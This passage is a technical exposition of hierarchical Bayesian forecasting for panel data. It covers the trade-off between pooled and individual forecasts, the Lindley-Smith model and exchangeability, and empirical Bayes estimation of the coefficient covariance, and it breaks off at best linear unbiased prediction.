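# Hierarchical Bayesian forecasting with panel data and its sensitivity to the prior

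## Forecasting many units from one panel

A panel is a data set that follows many units over time, such as countries year by year or price series month by month. Anyone forecasting every unit in a panel has to decide how much each forecast should draw on data from the other units. Hierarchical Bayesian forecasting does this by giving each unit its own regression coefficients but treating those coefficients as draws from a common distribution, which moves each unit's estimate part of the way towards the panel average. How far it moves depends on how much the coefficients vary across units, and the forecaster has to choose a prior distribution for that variation before seeing the data. In simulations, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, found the accuracy of such forecasts "highly sensitive to the choice of priors".

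Relatively few economic forecasters use panel methods. Most still fit a separate model to each series or a joint model to a handful of them. A useful first step in seeing what they might gain or lose from a panel is to compare two extremes without Bayesian methods. One extreme is to forecast each unit from its own data alone, and the other is to treat all units as identical.

### Two forecasts for the same country

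Zellner and Hong (1988), in *Forecasting International Growth Rates Using Bayesian Shrinkage and Other Procedures*, forecast the next year's growth of real output in 18 countries. Their equation relates a country's growth to its growth in the three preceding years, the real return on its stock market in the two preceding years, last year's growth of the real money supply, and last year's median stock return across countries. Including the intercept, the equation has eight coefficients to estimate for each country, and most countries had only 20 annual observations, from 1954 to 1973.

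In general notation the model is

y_it = θ_i'w_it + ε_it

where y_it is the outcome for unit i in period t, with i running from 1 to N and t from 1 to T. The vector w_it holds K regressors, including a constant, all of them known before period t. The vector θ_i holds the unit-level coefficients, the K numbers that belong to unit i alone, and θ_i'w_it multiplies each regressor by its coefficient and adds up the products. The noise ε_it has mean zero and variance σ²_i. In the growth example N is 18, K is 8 and T is 20 or a little less.

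The individual forecast uses only the unit's own history. If W_i is the T by K matrix of the unit's regressors and y_i is the column of its outcomes, least squares gives the estimate θ̂_i = (W_i'W_i)⁻¹W_i'y_i. The forecast is θ̂_i'w, where w holds the unit's regressors for the coming period. The pooled forecast is θ̃'w, where θ̃ is a single coefficient vector estimated from one regression on all units together. Units still get different pooled forecasts because their regressors differ. Zellner and Hong estimated 144 coefficients in 18 small regressions for the individual forecasts, and 8 coefficients in one regression with 343 country-years for the pooled forecasts.

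To compare methods, a forecaster typically holds back the last part of the sample, forecasts each of those periods from earlier data only, and averages the squared errors to get the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). A panel produces one MSFE per unit, and these N values can be summarised in more than one sensible way. In *Panel Data Forecasting*, Pick and Timmermann (2024) start with the plain average over units, but point out that someone worried about a very bad forecast for any single unit might want to minimise the largest MSFE, and that this choice can change which method performs best.

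The MSFE ratio divides a method's MSFE by that of the individual forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement. Pesaran and colleagues average MSFEs over units before dividing, which gives the most weight to units with large errors. An earlier version of their paper, *Forecasting With Panel Data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2022), instead used the median of the unit-by-unit ratios.

### Estimation noise against heterogeneity

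The noise ε in the coming period adds σ²_i to the MSFE whatever the method. The rest of the MSFE comes from using the wrong coefficients. A forecaster who uses a vector a instead of the true θ_i makes the error ε − (a − θ_i)'w. The two forecasts differ only in how a departs from θ_i.

For the individual forecast the gap between θ̂_i and θ_i is sampling noise, with covariance matrix σ²_i(W_i'W_i)⁻¹. This gives

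MSFE (individual) = σ²_i + σ²_i w'(W_i'W_i)⁻¹w

The matrix W_i'W_i is a sum with one term per period, so it grows roughly in proportion to T and its inverse shrinks like 1/T. The formula does not include other units' coefficients, so the individual forecast is no worse however unusual those units are.

The pooled estimate has much less sampling noise, since it averages over all N units. In a large panel θ̃ settles close to the mean coefficient vector, and what remains is the distance between that mean and θ_i. Write Σ for the coefficient covariance matrix, the K by K matrix that records how much the coefficients vary and covary across units. Then

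MSFE (pooled) = σ²_i + w'Σw + a remainder of order 1/N

and nothing in w'Σw shrinks as T grows. Pesaran and colleagues derived both results in the 2022 version, under the assumption that a unit's coefficients are unrelated to its regressors. That assumption fails in the growth example, where the regressors include past growth: a country with a high intercept will also tend to have high past growth. The 2026 version drops the assumption, and the structure survives. The excess error of individual forecasts still falls with T, while the excess error of pooled forecasts stays put even when N and T both go to infinity.

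The trade-off also arises when the coefficients are treated as fixed unknown numbers instead of random ones. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, find that in this setting the variance of the prediction is about C/T for individual estimates and C/(NT) for pooled ones, where C is a constant, but pooling adds a squared bias from the differences between units' slopes. They also criticise the common practice of deciding whether to pool by testing whether all slopes are equal. In a panel with many units, such a test detects tiny differences, so it discourages pooling in cases where pooling would have forecast better. Some heterogeneity is nearly always present, so the forecaster needs to know whether ignoring it would add more forecast error than the estimation noise from allowing for it.

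### A case with one coefficient

The arithmetic is easy when each unit has a single coefficient. Let σ² = 1 and let the regressor have a mean square of 1, in the sample and in the forecast period. Then W_i'W_i is about T and the individual forecast's excess error, meaning its MSFE beyond the unavoidable σ², is about 1/T. Now suppose the coefficients spread evenly over an interval of width 0.5, as the coefficient on last period's outcome does in one of the designs that Pesaran and colleagues simulate. A uniform distribution of width a has variance a²/12, here 0.0208. With N large enough to ignore the noise in the pooled estimate, the comparison looks like this:

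| Periods per unit (T) | Excess error, individual | Excess error, pooled | MSFE ratio of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.97 |
| 48 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 1.01 |

The ranking flips at T = 48, where 1/T equals the variance of the coefficients. That is four years of monthly data or 48 years of annual data. In general, for one coefficient, the ranking flips when T equals σ² divided by the product of the regressor's mean square and the coefficient variance. Pooling therefore stays ahead for longer when outcomes are noisier, and doubling the width of the interval to 1 lowers the flip from 48 periods to 12.

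Gains from pooling tend to look small in MSFE ratios because irreducible noise dominates both MSFEs. At T = 20, pooling removes more than half of the avoidable error, yet the MSFE falls by less than 3 percent. There is more avoidable error when the model has more coefficients. When the coming period's regressors resemble those of the past, the individual forecast's excess error is roughly σ²K/T, and rather more in short samples. With eight coefficients and twenty years of data, it is 40 percent of the noise variance or more.

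The same reversal is larger in simulations with several varying coefficients. Pesaran and colleagues generated panels of 100 units in which the intercept and the coefficients on last period's outcome and one other regressor all differ across units, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. With moderate heterogeneity, and regressors one standard deviation away from their averages in the forecast period, the pooled forecast had an MSFE ratio of 0.87 at T = 20, 1.16 at T = 50 and 1.24 at T = 100. With the strongest heterogeneity they tried, the ratio was already above 1 at T = 20, at 1.05, and rose to 1.57 at T = 100.

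The results depend heavily on the regressors' values in the forecast period. In the same moderate design, with the regressors exactly at their averages, the pooled ratio is 0.86 at T = 20 and still only 1.01 at T = 100. A likely explanation is that the pooled regression, which has one intercept for all units, uses last period's outcome as a proxy for the unit-specific intercepts it lacks. This works tolerably for a unit at its own average but badly for one away from it. Heterogeneity therefore affects some forecasts in a panel more than others, because the term w'Σw changes with w.

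In *Pooling in Dynamic Panel-Data Models*, Hoogstrate, Palm and Pfann (2000) studied pooled forecasts of GDP growth and showed, by theory and simulation, that the advantage of pooling in small samples can wear off as the sample grows.

### Prior and posterior

A forecaster can also choose a position between the extremes by moving a unit's own least-squares estimate part of the way towards the common mean. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero (2026), in *Machine Learning and Shrinkage in Dynamic Panel Forecasting*, describe it as a middle ground that accepts a controlled bias in return for lower variance. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for how far to move the estimate.

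A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about an unknown quantity before using a given set of data. For one country's coefficient, the prior might be a bell curve centred on the average coefficient of all countries. The prior variance determines how far from that average the country's coefficient could plausibly lie. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the country's own data to give the posterior distribution. The posterior mean is the natural coefficient to use in a forecast under squared-error loss.

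With a normal prior and normal noise of known variance, the posterior mean has a simple form, which Clark and Huber (2026), in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*, set out for a single coefficient. Let θ̂_i be the unit's least-squares estimate with sampling variance V_i, and let the prior have mean μ and variance τ². Then

posterior mean = (θ̂_i/V_i + μ/τ²) / (1/V_i + 1/τ²)

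The posterior mean for unit i is an average of the unit's own estimate and the common prior mean, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. More observations reduce V_i, the variance of the unit's own estimate, and so move the weight towards that estimate. A unit with no observations gets the prior mean.

In the one-coefficient example, 1/V_i is 20 at T = 20, and 1/τ² is 48 if the prior variance matches the true 0.0208. The unit's own estimate therefore gets 20/68 of the weight, about 29 percent, and the common mean gets the rest. The expected excess error of this weighted forecast is 1/68, or 0.015, compared with 0.021 for the pooled forecast and 0.050 for the individual one. At 48 periods, the weights are equal, and the pooled and individual forecasts have the same expected excess error.

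The rule also adapts to panels in which some units have much longer histories than others. Clark and Huber estimate the responses of 43 US price series to supply-chain and oil shocks. This task differs from forecasting but involves the same weighting problem. At the longest horizon, some series have as few as 33 usable observations and others have more than 500. The rule automatically places the short series close to the common mean and the long ones close to their own estimates. Clark and Huber are also careful about the common mean, because gasoline and hospital services need not react alike to the same shock, and shrinking strongly towards the wrong mean harms the estimates.

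The discussion so far takes the prior variance as given. Zellner and Hong varied the amount of shrinkage in the growth data, using estimates of the form (θ̂_i + γθ̃)/(1 + γ), where γ = 0 gives the individual forecast and a very large γ gives the pooled one. They compared one-year-ahead forecasts for 1974 to 1984. Full pooling beat the individual forecasts in 13 of the 18 countries. It cut the MSFE for France to 0.43 times that of the individual forecasts, but raised it by 70 percent for the United States. Partial pooling worked best for Germany, where γ = 2, which moves the estimate two thirds of the way to the pooled one, gave a ratio of 0.62, against 0.77 for full pooling. The best forecasts for the United States moved only one third of the way to the pooled estimate.

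These country-by-country optima warrant some caution because each rests on at most eleven forecast errors, and Zellner and Hong could identify them only after the outcomes were known. Some of the difference between France and the United States must be luck. Even with that hindsight, giving each country its own best γ lowered the median root mean squared error only to 2.01 percentage points, from 2.13 with a common γ of 5.

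A forecaster in 1973 had no such table. The posterior mean depends on τ², or on the whole matrix Σ when there are several coefficients, and nobody observes either. The panel provides only noisy estimates of the coefficients, and their scatter reflects both real differences between countries and sampling error. Twenty years of data on each of eighteen countries are therefore consistent with quite different amounts of shrinkage towards the common mean.

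## The Lindley-Smith model: coefficients as draws from a common distribution

The growth problem has the same structure as an older one in educational testing. American colleges predict students' grades from test scores, and the regression coefficients differ between colleges. Around 1970 the psychometrician Melvin Novick suggested to Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith, two statisticians at University College London, that combining the data from all the colleges might improve the estimates for each one. Lindley and Smith worked out how to do this in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (1972), and forecasters still use their model widely.

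### Three stages

In panel notation, with N(m, C) for a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix C, the model is

Stage 1, the data: y_i given θ_i and σ² ~ N(W_iθ_i, σ²I)

Stage 2, the coefficients: θ_i given θ̄ and Σ ~ N(θ̄, Σ), independently across units

Stage 3, the hyperpriors: prior distributions for θ̄, Σ and σ²

Stage 1 is the regression from the previous section with normal noise and, for simplicity, one noise variance σ² for all units. Lindley and Smith also allowed each unit its own noise variance and treated those variances as draws from a common distribution, which pulls them towards a central value as well. Stage 2 introduces the common mean θ̄ and the coefficient covariance matrix Σ. For stage 3 they gave θ̄ a uniform prior over all possible values, σ² a prior from the inverse chi-squared family, and Σ the inverse-Wishart prior that later became conventional. *Stochastic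 search selection for heterogeneous panel data models* (Pick, 2026) restates the model with a normal prior on θ̄ instead.

The third stage makes the units informative about one another. Belgium's data affect the French forecast because θ̄ and Σ are unknown and every country's history is evidence about them. If a forecaster knew θ̄, Σ and σ² exactly, the estimate of France's coefficients would depend only on French data and the known distribution.

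### What exchangeability asserts

Lindley and Smith based stage 2 on exchangeability, an idea of the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Unknown quantities are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same under every permutation of their labels:

p(θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_N) = p(θ_π(1), θ_π(2), …, θ_π(N)) for every permutation π

A forecaster who judges the coefficients of 18 countries to be exchangeable holds the same opinion about France's coefficients as about Belgium's before seeing any data, and the same opinion about any pair or triple of countries as about any other. The forecaster may be sure that the countries differ but has no reason to say in advance which will have the high coefficients.

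Exchangeable coefficients have the same prior distribution, but their values can differ. Having the same prior distribution is not enough to make coefficients exchangeable. Suppose the coefficients of three regions have the same prior distribution, but the first two regions are neighbours whose coefficients are probably more correlated with each other than with the third region's. Swapping the labels of the second and third regions would change the joint distribution, so the coefficients are not exchangeable.

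Exchangeable coefficients are usually not independent. They are independent only given the common mean and variance. If each unit has one coefficient with variance τ² around the common mean, and the forecaster's uncertainty about that mean has variance v, then any two units' coefficients have covariance v and correlation v/(v + τ²). Learning that France's coefficient is high therefore raises the forecaster's expectation for Belgium's.

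Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, extending de Finetti's result, proved in 1955 that if a forecaster judges units exchangeable however many there are, their joint distribution must be a mixture of independent draws from a common distribution. Stages 2 and 3 of the model have this form. The theorem requires exchangeability for any number of units because successive draws without replacement from a small urn are exchangeable but are not such a mixture. The theorem does not support the additional assumption that the common distribution is normal.

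When Lindley and Smith presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, John Nelder opened the discussion and argued that nobody has to be a Bayesian to use these ideas. He described the model as adding the information that the coefficients are a random sample from a "hyper-population". Bayesian or not, the analyst has to judge whether the units belong to the same population.

### The posterior mean for known Σ

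Start with one coefficient per unit and suppose θ̄, τ² and σ² are known. Let q be the mean square of the unit's regressor, so that the least-squares estimate θ̂_i has sampling variance σ²/(Tq). As a function of θ_i, the likelihood of the data is proportional to

exp[−(θ̂_i − θ_i)² / (2σ²/(Tq))]

and the prior density is proportional to

exp[−(θ_i − θ̄)² / (2τ²)]

Multiplying them adds the exponents. The sum is quadratic in θ_i, so the posterior is normal, with its mean at the peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (θ̂_i − θ_i)Tq/σ² = (θ_i − θ̄)/τ², and solving for θ_i gives

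posterior mean = λθ̂_i + (1 − λ)θ̄, with λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/(Tq))

This is the precision-weighted average from the previous section, rewritten with a weight λ on the unit's own data. λ depends only on the ratio Tqτ²/σ², so doubling the number of periods has the same effect on it as doubling the variance across units or halving the noise variance.

Lindley and Smith also worked out how wrong τ² can be before shrinkage does harm. Let s² be the actual variance of the N coefficients. On average over the units, the shrunken estimates have a smaller mean squared error than least squares whenever

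s² < 2τ² + σ²/(Tq)

In the example from the previous section, with T = 20, σ² = q = 1 and τ² = 0.0208, the right-hand side is 0.092. Partial pooling therefore beats the individual estimates as long as the true variance of the coefficients is less than about four times the assumed variance. With 100 periods, the limit falls to two and a half times. A forecaster can therefore underestimate τ² by more in a short panel than in a long one and still gain from pooling, and the possible gain is also smaller in a long panel. The inequality applies to the average unit, so partial pooling can still be worse than the individual estimate for a particular unit.

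With K coefficients per unit, Σ replaces τ² and the weights become matrices. Lindley and Smith's result for exchangeable regressions is

posterior mean of θ_i = (W_i'W_i/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (W_i'W_iθ̂_i/σ² + Σ⁻¹θ̄)

The covariance matrix of the sampling errors is V_i = σ²(W_i'W_i)⁻¹, so the same expression can be written as θ̄ + Σ(Σ + V_i)⁻¹(θ̂_i − θ̄). With the uniform prior on θ̄, the formula holds with θ̄ replaced by a weighted average of the units' least-squares estimates. Unit i's weight is proportional to (Σ + V_i)⁻¹, so units with more precise estimates get more weight.

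With matrix weights, the estimate of one coefficient can affect the posterior mean of another. Suppose each unit has two coefficients that both vary across units with variance 0.1 and have a correlation of 0.8, and suppose the sampling errors are independent with variance 0.1. If a unit's first estimate is 1 above the common mean and its second is at the mean, the posterior mean places the first coefficient 0.40 above the common mean and the second 0.24 above it. The second coefficient moves because units with a high first coefficient tend to have a high second one. With a correlation of zero, the second would have stayed at the common mean and the first would have moved halfway to it. Forecasts therefore depend on the off-diagonal entries of Σ as well as on the variances.

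The pooled and individual forecasts are limiting cases. As Σ shrinks towards zero, Σ(Σ + V_i)⁻¹ goes to zero and every unit gets θ̄. The weights in θ̄ then approach V_i⁻¹, so θ̄ becomes the coefficient vector from one regression on all the data, which gives the pooled forecast. As Σ grows without limit, Σ(Σ + V_i)⁻¹ approaches the identity matrix and each unit keeps θ̂_i, which gives the individual forecast. Σ can also be large in some directions and small in others. If the intercepts have a very large variance and the slopes have zero variance, each unit gets its own intercept and all units have the same slopes, as in the fixed-effects model of econometrics.

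### Averaging over the posterior

A forecast needs the distribution of the next outcome given the data, which econometricians call the predictive distribution. For known θ̄, Σ and σ² it is normal. Its mean is the posterior mean of θ_i multiplied by the coming period's regressors w, and its variance is

σ² + w'(W_i'W_i/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹w

The second term is the remaining uncertainty about the unit's coefficients. Inserting only the posterior mean into the regression equation gives the same point forecast but omits this term, so the forecast interval is too narrow.

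When Σ is unknown, the forecaster computes the forecast for each possible Σ and averages the results, weighting each by its posterior probability. This differs from inserting a single estimate of Σ, because the weight λ is not a linear function of τ². Suppose that in the one-coefficient example T = 20 and the data leave two values of τ² equally probable, 0.005 and 0.08. The weights on the unit's own data are 0.09 and 0.62, so the averaged forecast uses 0.35. Inserting the average variance, 0.0425, would give 0.46. The posterior probabilities also depend on the hyperprior for Σ, so a different hyperprior can change the forecast even with the same data.

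### Units that do not fit the common distribution

Lindley and Smith warned that their estimates make sense only where exchangeability is realistic. Their example was a field trial in which some plant varieties are controls and the others are experimental. An agronomist knows beforehand that the two kinds may yield differently, so the labels are informative. They proposed treating the varieties as exchangeable within each kind.

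Ignoring visible groups can make forecasts much worse. Suppose half the units in a panel have coefficients close to 0.2 and the other half close to 0.8, with a variance of 0.0025 inside each half, and T = 20 and σ² = q = 1 as before. A single common distribution has mean 0.5, far from every unit's coefficient, and variance 0.0925. Shrinking towards 0.5 with the best weight gives an excess error of 0.032, compared with 0.050 for individual forecasts. Shrinking each unit towards its own group's mean gives 0.0024. The single distribution misses most of this improvement because the gap between the groups raises its variance, which weakens the shrinkage.

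Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, gave a medical example in which ignoring the patients' sex reverses the conclusion. Half of 80 patients received a treatment, and 50 percent of them recovered, against 40 percent of the controls. Yet among both men and women, the recovery rate was 10 points higher without the treatment. The treatment looked better overall because most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often. Lindley and Novick treated the patients as exchangeable given their sex, but argued that no calculation on the data alone can decide which grouping is appropriate. They preferred the ungrouped comparison when the same numbers described two varieties of plant instead of treatment and control, and tall and short plants instead of men and women. In a panel, a slope common to all units can likewise have the opposite sign to the slope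 inside every group.

Lindley and Smith's second stage is a linear regression, so the mean of a unit's coefficients can depend on known characteristics such as region or industry. For cases where the forecaster suspects that the units form groups but cannot identify them, Pick describes an extension in which the units fall into clusters, each with its own mean vector and covariance matrix. Each covariance matrix is then estimated from fewer units, so the estimate depends more on its hyperprior.

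Pooling can also work badly when one unit is unusual, because under a normal second stage every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, and the most extreme estimates therefore move the furthest. In the earlier example, with τ² = 0.0208 and T = 20, take a unit whose true coefficient is 1 above the mean, or seven standard deviations. Its estimate moves 71 percent of the way back, and its excess error is 0.50, ten times that of its individual forecast. In a panel of 20 units, it also raises the variance of the coefficients from about 0.02 to about 0.07, which doubles the weight on the other units' own noisy data. Those units lose some of the benefit of pooling, while the unusual unit's estimate still moves much too far. A second-stage distribution with heavier tails than the normal would reduce both effects. Pick's version of the model instead has heavy tails in the stage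 1 noise, which protects against units with unusually volatile outcomes but not against units with unusual coefficients.

Stage 2 draws θ_i from the same distribution whatever the unit's regressors are. This cannot be right when last period's outcome is a regressor, as in the growth example, even if the units form a single, well-behaved group. Econometricians call this problem correlated heterogeneity. Pesaran and colleagues measure it by the expected value of w_it w_it'η_i, where η_i = θ_i − θ̄ is the unit's deviation from the common mean, and observe that heterogeneity is always correlated in dynamic panels. Pesaran and Smith (1995) had shown in *Estimating long-run relationships from dynamic heterogeneous panels* that when coefficients differ randomly, pooling gives an unbiased estimate of their mean in a static panel, but an inconsistent one in a dynamic panel, where the estimate does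 not converge to the true mean however much data there is. They illustrated the difference with labour demand in 38 British industries over 30 years.

Let each unit follow y_it = β_i y_i,t−1 + ε_it with noise variance 1, where half the units have β_i = 0.2 and half have 0.8. A unit's outcomes have variance 1/(1 − β_i²), which is 1.04 for the first half and 2.78 for the second. A pooled regression weights each unit in proportion to that variance, so the more persistent units count for more, and the pooled coefficient is 0.64 instead of the true average, 0.5.

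The hierarchical estimate of the common mean is less biased than the pooled estimate because it averages the units' separate estimates with weights proportional to 1/(τ² + V_i). At T = 20, V_i is 0.048 for the less persistent units and 0.018 for the others. With τ² at its true value of 0.09, the estimated common mean is about 0.54, and the bias disappears as T grows. If the forecaster instead uses τ² = 0.001, the weights are nearly those of the pooled regression and the estimate is 0.63. A hyperprior that holds Σ too close to zero therefore shrinks each unit's estimate too far and also brings back the bias that Pesaran and Smith found in pooling. These figures ignore a further bias of order 1/T that least squares has in any short autoregression, which averaging cannot remove because all units share it.

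### Unknown Σ in 1972

Lindley and Smith regarded the assumption of known variances as the main obstacle to applying their theory. The full Bayesian answer requires integrals over Σ and σ² with no closed form. They replaced the integrals by an approximation, taking the values of all the unknowns that jointly make the posterior density highest, the joint mode. The procedure is iterative. For a trial Σ, compute the shrunken estimates θ*_i from the formula above. Then compute a new Σ from their scatter,

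Σ = [S + sum over i of (θ*_i − θ̄*)(θ*_i − θ̄*)'] / (N + ν − K − 2)

where θ̄* is the average of the θ*_i, and S and ν are the scale matrix and degrees of freedom of the inverse-Wishart prior. Repeat until the numbers stop changing. Of this choice of prior they wrote that they were "not too happy with this assumption".

Each pass tends to produce a Σ that is too small, because it is computed from the scatter of the shrunken estimates, which are closer together than the true coefficients. The smaller Σ then causes more shrinkage in the next pass. In the one-coefficient example with T = 20, many units and a hyperprior that contributes nothing, the iteration starts from the true variance of 0.0208 and goes to 0.0061, then 0.0008, then 0.00002. It ends at complete pooling although the coefficients differ. In this setting the iteration can settle at a positive value only if the true variance is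 at least three times the sampling variance of the individual estimates, which here would take 144 periods. Lindley and Smith reported the extreme form of this in a related example, where setting the prior degrees of freedom to zero makes all the estimated effects zero, because data contain little information about a variance that is small relative to the noise.

Leonard (2021), in *chapter 4 continued pragmatic seventies*, part of a personal history of the field, calls this a "collapsing phenomenon" and a conceptual error in the method. Leonard's remedy is to estimate the variances from their marginal posterior, after integrating out the coefficients. In the example this amounts to adding each unit's posterior variance, 0.0147, to the scatter of 0.0061, which restores 0.0208. Leonard also lists later work that found the joint-mode estimates inferior. In one such paper, from 1996, Li Sun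 and colleagues showed that in a special case with many groups these estimates can be far worse than maximum likelihood, whatever prior values the analyst picks.

Lindley and Smith's 1972 paper included an encouraging forecasting test, which Novick and three colleagues had carried out with a similar method. They estimated grade equations for 22 colleges on 1968 students, with four test scores and an intercept as regressors and between 105 and 739 students per college, and then predicted the grades of the 1969 students. With all the 1968 data, the mean squared error was 0.5502 for the Bayesian estimates and 0.5596 for least squares, a ratio of 0.98. With a random quarter of the 1968 students, the errors were 0.5603 and 0.6208, a ratio of 0.90. The Bayesian estimates from a quarter of the data therefore predicted almost as well as least squares did from all of it. Lindley and Smith reported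 that the hyperprior's constants hardly affected the analysis because the samples were large.

Leonard doubts this last point. By his recollection of a conversation in 1971, Paul Jackson, one of the four who ran the test, had raised a supposedly negligible degrees-of-freedom value until the collapse became less evident. Leonard concedes that his memory may be faulty, and nothing in the paper confirms it. The general objection is stronger. There was only one test, and the four made the forecasts about two years after colleges had recorded the grades, so they could have tried several settings. Lindley and Smith cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from one numerical study.

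### What the Gibbs sampler made possible

The integrals remained the practical obstacle until the end of the 1980s. Gelfand, Hills and colleagues, including Smith, removed it in *Illustration of Bayesian Inference in Normal Data Models Using Gibbs Sampling* (1989), a report that became a journal article in 1990. They used the Gibbs sampler, a simulation method that draws each group of unknowns in turn from its distribution given the rest. After enough rounds, the draws behave like a sample from the joint posterior, so any average over the posterior can be estimated by averaging over the draws.

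Gelfand and colleagues fitted the model to 30 young rats, each weighed once a week for five weeks. Each rat has its own straight growth line, so the model has 60 unit-level coefficients, two common means, three distinct entries in Σ and one noise variance, 66 unknowns in all. The sampler converged after about 35 rounds. They compared it with the best of the earlier approximations, which inserts point estimates of the variances into the normal formula. For the average growth rate, this approximation was perhaps tolerable on all 150 weights but very poor when they cut the data to 90 or 75. Some rats then had only one weight left. Least squares cannot fit a line through one point, so it gives no individual forecast for such a rat, but the hierarchical model can forecast its next four weights. To make these forecasts, they averaged the predictive distribution over the sampler's draws, which carries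 the uncertainty about Σ into the forecast interval.

Results still depended on the hyperprior after the computational problem was solved. Gelfand and colleagues analysed six batches of five observations in which the batch averages were closer together than noise alone would typically produce, so the standard estimate of the variance between batches was negative, at −1.3. The sampler handled these data without difficulty, but when the researchers gave the variance between batches a proper but weak prior and varied the prior's scale, the posterior was virtually a copy of the prior each time.

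## Close relatives of the hierarchical forecast: empirical Bayes, random coefficients and forecast combination

Gelfand and colleagues had only six batches of data, which gave too little information about the variance between batches to outweigh any prior. A panel with several hundred units gives much more, and many forecasters with such panels do not set a hyperprior. They use empirical Bayes instead, estimating θ̄ and Σ from the panel and treating the estimates as known in the shrinkage formula.

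### An estimate in place of the hyperprior

Pesaran and colleagues take their empirical Bayes forecast from Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu, whose *Bayes Estimation of Short-run Coefficients in Dynamic Panel Data Models* (1998) appeared in final form in 1999. The steps are simple. Run least squares on each unit to get θ̂_i and an estimate σ̂²_i of its noise variance. Let m be the plain average of the θ̂_i, and let Σ̂ be their sample covariance matrix. The estimate for unit i is then

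θ̂_i,EB = (W_i'W_i/σ̂²_i + Σ̂⁻¹)⁻¹ (W_i'y_i/σ̂²_i + Σ̂⁻¹m)

or, as a weighted average,

θ̂_i,EB = A_iθ̂_i + (I − A_i)m, with A_i = (I + σ̂²_i(W_i'W_i)⁻¹Σ̂⁻¹)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A_i is the matrix Σ(Σ + V_i)⁻¹ from the Lindley-Smith model with estimates in place of the true values.

The full Bayesian forecast averages over the posterior of θ̄, Σ and the noise variances, while the empirical Bayes forecast uses a single estimate of each. These estimates are sometimes inaccurate. In Zellner and Hong's growth panel, with 20 years and eight coefficients, each estimated noise variance σ̂²_i has 12 degrees of freedom, so if the noise is normal, its standard deviation is about 41 percent of the true variance. Lindley and Smith had proposed pulling such variances towards a central value, but this empirical Bayes estimator does not do this.

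Empirical Bayes forecasts shrink every unit towards the plain average m, which econometricians call the mean group estimator and which can perform poorly in short panels. Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu used a full Bayesian calculation by simulation to estimate the average coefficients, not to forecast. They proved that their estimator and the mean group estimator become equivalent as N and T both grow, provided N does not grow too fast. In short and moderate panels, their simulations favoured the Bayesian estimator. Hsiao and Pesaran (2004), in *Random Coefficient Panel Data Models*, add that the mean group estimator can be severely biased in autoregressions when T is very small.

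### Why the usual estimate overstates heterogeneity

The larger problem is Σ̂. Each least-squares estimate differs from the common mean for two reasons,

θ̂_i − θ̄ = (θ_i − θ̄) + (θ̂_i − θ_i)

The first term is the real difference between the unit and the average, with covariance matrix Σ. The second is sampling error, with covariance matrix V_i. If the two are uncorrelated, their covariance matrices add up, and averaging over units gives

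expected value of Σ̂ = Σ + (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_N)/N

for a sample covariance matrix with divisor N − 1. The usual plug-in therefore overstates heterogeneity by the average sampling variance, as Pick and Timmermann also show. More units do not help, because the excess depends only on how noisy each unit's estimate is.

In the one-coefficient example with T = 20 and σ² = 1, the sampling variance is 0.05 and the true coefficient variance is 0.0208, so Σ̂ converges to 0.0708, more than three times the true variance. The table shows the effect on the forecast in a large panel, for that coefficient variance and two others. The individual forecast's excess error is 0.050 in every row.

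| True coefficient variance | Weight on own estimate, true variance | Weight on own estimate, plug-in | Excess error, true variance | Excess error, plug-in | Excess error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 0.0208 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.0833 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.083 |

When all units are equally noisy, the plug-in weight on each unit's own estimate is (τ² + V)/(τ² + 2V), which is at least one half whatever the data. Even if all units are identical, the forecaster moves each estimate only halfway to the mean. The joint-mode iteration of Lindley and Smith has the opposite problem, because it can pool the units completely even when they differ.

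The plug-in's error is the safer one when the benchmark is the individual forecast. Expected squared error is a quadratic function of the weight, lowest at the correct weight, and the plug-in weight always lies between the correct weight and 1, which gives the individual forecast. In a large panel with regressors unrelated to the noise, the plug-in forecast therefore beats the individual forecast on average, however little the units have in common. This fits the simulations of Pesaran and colleagues, in which empirical Bayes never did worse on average than individual forecasts. However, the plug-in forecast gains less than it could when the units are much alike.

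Around 1970, P. A. V. B. Swamy proposed correcting Σ̂ by subtracting the average estimated sampling variance from it. The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it may not be a valid covariance matrix. With a single coefficient, it can be negative. In the example, if the coefficients are normal and the noise variance is known, this happens in about one panel in five when N = 18 and about one in a hundred when N = 100.

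With several coefficients, subtracting the sampling variances can give an invalid covariance matrix even when every estimated variance is positive. Suppose the sample variances of two coefficients are both 0.10, their sample covariance is 0.06, and the sampling errors are independent, each with variance 0.05. Subtracting the sampling variances leaves variances of 0.05 and a covariance of 0.06, which implies a correlation of 1.2 and a variance of −0.02 for the difference between the two coefficients.

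Swamy's solution, which Hsiao and Pesaran report, was to skip the subtraction whenever the corrected matrix fails. The uncorrected matrix is always a valid covariance matrix, it is normally invertible when there are more units than coefficients, and its bias disappears as T grows. But this remedy switches to the overstated matrix in the panels where heterogeneity looks smallest, so shrinkage drops abruptly when the data suggest more is needed. A full Bayesian analysis avoids both the invalid matrix and the abrupt drop, because a prior on Σ gives probability only to valid covariance matrices, but the forecaster has to choose that prior.

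### Best linear unbiased prediction

Someone who wants no priors on parameters can reach the same shrinkage formula from the theory of regression with random coefficients. Write each unit's coefficients as θ̄ plus a random deviation η_i with covariance matrix Σ. The unit's data are then

y_i = W_iθ̄ + v_i, with v_i = W_iη_i + ε_i

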